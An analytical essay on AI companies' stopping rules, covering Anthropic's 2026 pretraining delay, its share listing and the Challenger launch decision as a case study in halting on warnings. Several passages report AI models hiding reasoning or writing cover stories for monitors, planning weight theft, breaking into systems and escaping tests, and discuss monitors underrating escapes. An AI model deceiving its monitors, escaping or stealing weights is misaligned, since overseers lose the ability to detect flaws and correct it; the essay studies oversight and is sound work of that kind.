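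Version 3.0 comes closest to covering misconduct. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument may include evidence that the models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". A confirmed confession of sabotage would badly damage that argument. But Anthropic has promised to delay its work over such a failure only in the two situations described earlier. If a careless competitor were close behind, Anthropic's leaders would have to use their own discretion in weighing the confession.

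An advantage of halting at a fixed perplexity, rather than in response to confessions, is that it gives models no reason to hide their faults. Self-reports could instead help developers decide when to resume work. Developers who reached a shared limit could plant known faults in test models and agree to go no further until the models reported, say, 95% of them. The decision would depend on how accurately the models were measured to report faults, so no single confession would stop the work, and more reliable confessions would help it restart.

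## Anthropic's delayed training run and its stock market listing

After Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, none of its published rules clearly required it to hold back a model while less careful competitors were close behind. In autumn 2026 it nevertheless delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. The company sold shares to the public for the first time after deciding on the delay but before publicising it widely.

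On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that no safety or security incident caused the delay, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted for discussion in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide.

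If that is right, no confession, monitor, test or outsider revealed a flaw that led to this halt, so the case is poor evidence of how a company responds to a disclosed flaw. But it provides some rare evidence about *C*, the cost of halting, which an overseer has to weigh against the possible harm.

### What Anthropic held back

The delay applies to one large training run. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up for some of the delay but far from all of it.

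Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that train and run its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and began keeping its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can access. Anthropic also gives up the work that the people making these changes could have done on the next model.

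The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says the pause applies to new frontier releases in general, while the blog Tech Trenches says it applies to "some newer models". Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began later or did not cover them.

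### A 14-day wait before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. They may still use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

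The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. A waiting period gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

The effect depends on how long each generation takes to build. If a company could do nothing towards the next model during the wait, it could build this many generations a year:

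| Time to build one generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 1 week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's rule makes little difference when each generation takes 12 weeks. It would matter much more if AI cut that time to one week, but the company could still build 17 generations a year, and a two-week wait may be too short to find a fault that appears only after months of work. Amodei's proposed law would limit the company to about four or five generations a year. These figures overstate the slowdown, since researchers could keep working with an older model during the wait.

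The 14-day rule is a small stopping rule set in advance, and it applies whether or not anyone has found a flaw. Its weakness, as Tech Trenches points out, is that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and Amodei does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a log of how staff used the model. Anthropic also calls the rule an experiment, so the company can presumably end it.

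### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. It said it had put off pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

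Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives figures that make the warning plausible. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so it has to keep producing new models to maintain its income. It had also committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, regardless of how its business performs.

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, some 45% more than in the second. If the delay stopped this growth for six weeks and it then resumed at the same rate, revenue from then on would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or roughly $2.7 billion less on $17 billion a quarter. The real cost is probably much lower, because Anthropic can still win customers with its existing models.

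Anthropic could also afford the delay. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold any shares to the public.

The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence of what executives expected. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a specialist in share offerings who says companies commonly list many risks in these documents. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down how much it would give up for safety and presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together.

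Anthropic told investors it was delaying the training run to improve protection against theft, which made the delay easier to justify to them. Such protection keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and hostile states, but it also protects the company's most valuable property. In November, Amodei said improving the model's alignment was another reason for the delay.

### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the most on record. On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay came out, they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors seemed at first to have rewarded Anthropic for delaying training, which it had warned them might cost them money.

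But they had known about most of the delay for five weeks, and anyone who bought at the offering could have read about it beforehand. The essay gave a somewhat longer minimum delay and announced other measures, but those details alone seem unlikely to have added about $190 billion to the company's value in a day.

*Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists three other possible causes: reports of a coming Anthropic announcement about encryption, speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and the shares' entry into MSCI indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains, and their purchases can push up the price.

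Index buying is unlikely to explain the whole rise either. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) reports an estimate that funds tracking all the major indexes could buy over $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month, but investors traded about 377 million shares, worth roughly $38 billion, on 30 November alone. MSCI had also announced the change well in advance, so other traders had time to buy early. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

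The essay may have helped for a reason unrelated to the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reports that this passage drew attention as shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell. Investors who took the passage as a sign of future Claude sales would have had a reason to buy Anthropic's shares even if they disliked the delay.

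The shares were also very volatile. Before the essay appeared, they had risen 24% in two days, from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to a close of $91.88 on 27 November. One day's trading in such a new stock can't show what investors thought of a six-week delay. It shows at most that announcing a delay didn't cause a collapse, which might still encourage executives who fear one.

### What outsiders can check

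Tech Trenches argues that outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of both the original November date and when pretraining starts. On the forum where StanislavKrym posted the passage, a commenter asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent this time on later stages of training anyway.

The prospectus is some evidence against this. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a sham. But neither safeguard would reveal whether the company had chosen a November date it never seriously expected to meet.

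Outside evaluators could check that quite easily. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, who could compare the original schedule with its records of computer use. But Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

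Critics also point out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic therefore gave up little or no immediate revenue before the listing. But the releases don't show that the delay was fake, because those models were already well advanced, and a later start to pretraining would affect products that customers have not yet seen.

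Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. Amodei promises to extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company similarly told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release.

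Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants authorities to have the power to block the training, internal use or release of models that present unacceptable risks. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October was much weaker than what he describes. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The known damage from that summer's break-ins would probably not have met that test.

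### Six weeks in a close race

Amodei disagrees with those who think the delay is trivial. He says six weeks is "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

Six weeks of development also brings more progress than it used to. METR, which examined Anthropic's development between August and October, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that estimate, six weeks in late 2026 brought about as much improvement as 12 weeks in late 2025. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast would put the equivalent at about 8 to 18 weeks.

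Freedom Bunker reports that during Anthropic's delay, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first in an index of coding agents. OpenAI had paused its own training for part of the autumn and shelved a release, so Anthropic probably lost less ground to OpenAI than to Google. A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, but gave no number or date.

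Others think the delay is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

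Lifland and Amodei are judging the delay by different standards. Six weeks may be long compared with a company's lead over its rivals but much too short to solve the problems that justify the delay.

### Employees who feared their own models

Six days before the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gave a more alarming account. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

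Sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, overseers are losing one of their main ways of learning about flaws from the models themselves, at a time when they need it most.

Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These employees are well placed to know, but Mills does not name them or say how common their view is. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, and worried employees have more reason to speak to a reporter.

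OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited its delay to pretraining. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an important objection to the idea, reported by Mills, that companies might keep their best models for internal use. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model, so a halt that covers only public release would leave much of the danger in place.

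Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in premarket trading on the day this report appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The same reasoning that treats the rise on 30 November as a reward for caution would treat this fall as a punishment for danger, and the evidence for both interpretations is equally weak.

### Whether companies explain warnings away

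The employees' fear resembles a prediction in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. The piece says it's hard to get companies to turn off their sources of revenue. When AI models made plans to steal their own weights, it says, companies found reasons to dismiss each incident, such as that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. It predicts that companies will keep dismissing such incidents.

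Some events in 2026 fit this well. Anthropic at first blamed Claude's break-ins mainly on an operational failure. OpenAI gave a low severity rating to a dangerous command that had timed out, and its monitoring underrated some escapes that had gained the agents nothing. Both ratings are close to the excuse that the AI was too incompetent to succeed.

But the companies did not keep to those explanations, which shows that they do not always explain warnings away. Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation, and OpenAI paused training over an escape it could easily have dismissed as harmless, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

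The claim about revenue has held up better. The training pauses, suspended tests and postponed releases all affected models the companies were not yet selling. Neither company withdrew a model that was earning substantial revenue, and existing users kept access to Mythos 5 after its break-ins. Mills and Sabin said at the start of September that neither company was stopping.

Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so it doesn't test whether companies dismiss warnings. It does count against a stronger version of the claim about revenue, that a company will never risk future sales for safety. Amodei says Anthropic has taken that risk "at many points". He has said that it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts such losses and sometimes doesn't.

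The company may also recover part of the cost. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that customers sometimes do too. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but said he wanted companies to compete on safety instead. A delay that attracts staff and reassures customers is easier to choose than one that only loses money, so it's weaker evidence of what a company would sacrifice.

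A serious flaw in a model that customers already depend on would be a much harder test. More than four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so withdrawing the newest ones could cost it most of its income within days. This would give the company a strong incentive to decide that the flaw was less serious than it looked.

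## The Challenger launch: engineers' warnings and the decision to fly

On the evening of 27 January 1986, managers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, decided that a flaw was less serious than their engineers believed. Challenger took off the next morning and broke up 73 seconds later, killing the seven people aboard. The engineers had recognised the danger and recommended halting the launch, which would probably have prevented the accident, so the case is a good test of whether halting depends more on resolve than on skill.

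Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the accident to failed seals in one joint of the right-hand booster.

Thiokol's engineers suspected that cold made the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal in time. On a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C), hot gas had got past a main ring and blackened the grease between it and the backup. Tests early that year supported this. The engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate a joint opening at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. A booster joint has to seal within a fraction of a second. The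 forecast for Challenger's launch was 26 to 29°F, a few degrees below freezing.

### The teleconference

The main call between Thiokol and NASA began at about 8:45 pm. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, rejected the reasoning because gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to explain the leaks. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

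Thiokol's team then left the call for what they said would be five minutes, but they were gone for about thirty. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the Rogers Commission that he and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

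Mason, Lund and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a main ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the backup would seal if the main ring didn't. When Thiokol announced its new position, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Witnesses disagreed about how far NASA had forced the reversal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the company "was directed to reassess" its data because NASA would not accept the 53°F limit. Mulloy denied this, and Lund remembered a Thiokol manager asking for the break. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

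### Who heard the warning

The Commission mainly blamed a flawed decision process. The shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, and three other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, had decided not to tell Aldrich. The launch director said that with this information "we wouldn't have launched", although hindsight may have influenced that judgment. The Commission found that managers at Marshall tended to try to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards.

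OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position in July 2026, when they restarted hacking tests without knowing about the message board that colleagues had seen weeks earlier. In both cases, the people in charge had not received the warning, so a lack of courage does not explain their failure to act on it.

Mulloy phoned Aldrich that night to discuss rough seas that might keep ships from recovering parts of the boosters, including some parachutes. NASA's launch criteria required him to raise this, but they did not mention the temperature of the joints. He therefore considered Thiokol's concern a matter for his own level, and one that his team had resolved. He did not tell Aldrich about this risk to the crew.

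### What the written rules covered

NASA had a stopping rule for cold weather. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the launch criteria set a minimum air temperature of 31°F. The forecast was below that, but the launch was two hours late, and by then the air had warmed to 36°F, according to the Commission findings printed in the Los Angeles Times (1986). The launch therefore met the written limit, although the air was 15 degrees colder than at any previous launch.

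Mulloy used the lack of a rule for joint temperature to argue for flying. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Other witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. He said he might have used some of those words, but had meant that a permanent 53°F limit could delay launches that long.

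His objection had some merit against a permanent limit, which would have restricted every winter launch, but much less against waiting for a warmer day. In an earlier call that evening, Thiokol had suggested delaying only until noon or the afternoon. The recommendation combined a short delay with a much larger restriction on future launches, but NASA could have postponed this launch and argued about the permanent limit later.

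The remark about April is also the best-known evidence that the launch schedule influenced the decision. Boisjoly felt that his managers were under great pressure to launch, while Mason said NASA's comments made little difference to him. Even so, NASA had called off a launch attempt earlier the same day because of high crosswinds, which its written criteria covered. That halt provoked no comparable argument, which suggests that people can need less resolve to stop when there is a clear rule.

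But a rule gives little protection if one person can waive it. In July 1985, after an inspection found that a main O-ring had never sealed and the backup had eroded, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's procedures, the constraint was supposed to block launches until staff had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. According to the Rogers Commission, Mulloy then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's. Aldrich and his superiors apparently didn't know about the constraint, although NASA's rules required Marshall to report it to them. Five days before the launch, staff also mistakenly recorded the problem as closed, so it did not come up in Challenger's readiness review.

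The constraint applied to a different joint from the one that failed on Challenger. When the Commission asked Mulloy why he had not imposed a constraint on both kinds of joint, he said that the erosion of a backup ring was new, but that he had seen damage to main rings before.

### Proof that the shuttle would fail

Lund had spent years showing Marshall that Thiokol's boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he realised only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly quoted a colleague who thought the engineers had to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that the launch was unsafe.

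No engineer could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five seals held and one didn't, so a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. Demanding proof of failure sets the threshold for halting at a probability close to 100%. Under the rule that an overseer should halt when *p* is greater than *C* / *H*, that threshold makes sense only if losing the shuttle and its crew would be hardly worse than a delay.

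Not everyone on the call thought the burden of proof had shifted. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) quote another Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, who thought the discussion was very much like an ordinary readiness review. They also quote Hardy as saying that "no one in their right mind would knowingly accept increased flight risk" to save a few hours. Hardy may well have been sincere, but a manager who assumes risk hasn't increased until someone proves it has can accept a large increase without knowing it.

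The same thing happened the next morning over ice, which had formed all over the launch tower. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that the launch was safe, but NASA's managers didn't take this as a recommendation to stop. One Rockwell engineer said he had never used the words "no-go", but had told NASA that the company could not give the proof of safety NASA normally asked for. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and the ice irrelevant to the accident, but it criticised NASA for apparently asking a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

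### Damage that came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* appeared on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She argues that the decision to fly came out of years in which people accepted one small deviation after another until the risk looked normal, even though they were following the rules. She called this the normalisation of deviance.

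The Commission's history of the O-rings fits much of this account. The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. As more damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable. They relied on tests in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches, and later 0.125 inches. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol called the damage "not desirable" but "acceptable".

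Aldrich testified that Marshall's booster project did not class the erosion as an anomaly, and so left it out of the anomaly reports that would have brought it to his attention. After several years of treating the erosion this way, managers who reviewed the damage may not have felt they were taking an unusual risk. If so, more resolve would not have helped them. OpenAI's monitor made a related mistake in 2026, when it rated some escapes as less severe because the agents had gained nothing from them.

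The explanation works less well for the people closest to the hardware. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, came to believe the company should stop shipping boosters until it solved the problem, though he admitted he hadn't told the right people. Not everyone followed the procedures either, since Marshall broke a rule by keeping the launch constraint from Aldrich.

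### The engineers' charts

Another explanation is that the engineers analysed their evidence badly. The discussion that night compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, which had taken place at anything from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Rogers Commission plotted these flights, then added the undamaged ones. Its full count looks like this:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
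|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the results, but the pattern is much clearer than it was on the call.

In a 1989 paper, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the flight records to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. On those figures, a delay was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and crew would be more than about nine times as bad as the delay, and it plainly would be.

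The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because no earlier flight had launched with O-rings colder than 53°F. By that estimate, Challenger's joints might have had up to an 87% chance of holding. If they had held, NASA would probably have counted the flight as further evidence that the shuttle could fly safely in the cold.

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers' 13 charts, none of which showed temperature and damage together for all the flights. He argued that with the right graph, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

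Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it. The engineers knew the O-ring temperature for only two of the earlier flights, at 53 and 75°F. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at past launches and other data, but he received none of it. Even with the air temperatures, the engineers would have had to calculate how warm the rings were. On the January 1985 flight, for example, the air had reached 64°F, but the rings were still at 53°F after days of cold.

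Robison and his co-authors also think Tufte measured the wrong thing. His graph combined several kinds of damage into one score, but the engineers worried mainly about gas getting past a ring that had not sealed. The gas had left a small grey mark at 75°F and a much larger black one at 53°F. Boisjoly made that comparison during the call, and it answered Mulloy's main objection. But the O-rings had held in four ground tests at 47 to 50°F, so the engineers' evidence was mixed.

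Boisjoly had an obvious interest in defending the engineers, but the point about missing data is sound. The Commission assembled the temperatures after the accident, so the information existed, but nobody had given it to the people who asked for it. NASA's managers had also demanded numbers that NASA itself was better placed to supply. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA had assessed the risks to the shuttle as a whole only qualitatively, though it had made calculations for some of its parts.

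### What it would have taken to stop

Better analysis would have helped, but Thiokol could have stopped the launch without it. Hardy had said he would not fly against the company's advice, which effectively gave Thiokol a veto. Lund had already reached the right conclusion from the available evidence and needed only to stick to it. This is the strongest support the Challenger case offers for the view that halting depends on resolve.

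Lund may have persuaded himself that the objection was weak, rather than simply lost his nerve. He testified that he had tried to prove the motor wouldn't work and had failed. Mason recalled that the managers took comfort from tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them. Those tests showed how much erosion a ring could survive, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal in the first place. The managers needed the technical understanding to see the difference, and the judgement to halt on evidence that suggested danger without proving it.

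Boisjoly and Thompson had held firm, but they had no authority to stop the launch. Boisjoly believed that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it, so he stopped arguing once they had decided. McDonald kept objecting at the launch site and warned NASA's managers that he would not want to defend the decision to a board of inquiry. They told him it was not his concern. The engineers could not appeal to an independent board with the power to stop the launch. Reinartz and Mulloy could have taken the engineers' case to Aldrich, but they thought they had settled the matter.

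These warnings came from people who could argue back, not from the system under test. Boisjoly could fetch his photographs and explain why the black grease mattered. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a hacking test in January 2026, its requests failed and nobody saw them until August. An overseer who receives a model's warning must also judge whether the model is describing itself accurately. NASA's managers had no comparable reason to doubt the engineers' honesty, but they disputed what Thiokol's data meant, and the launch still went ahead.
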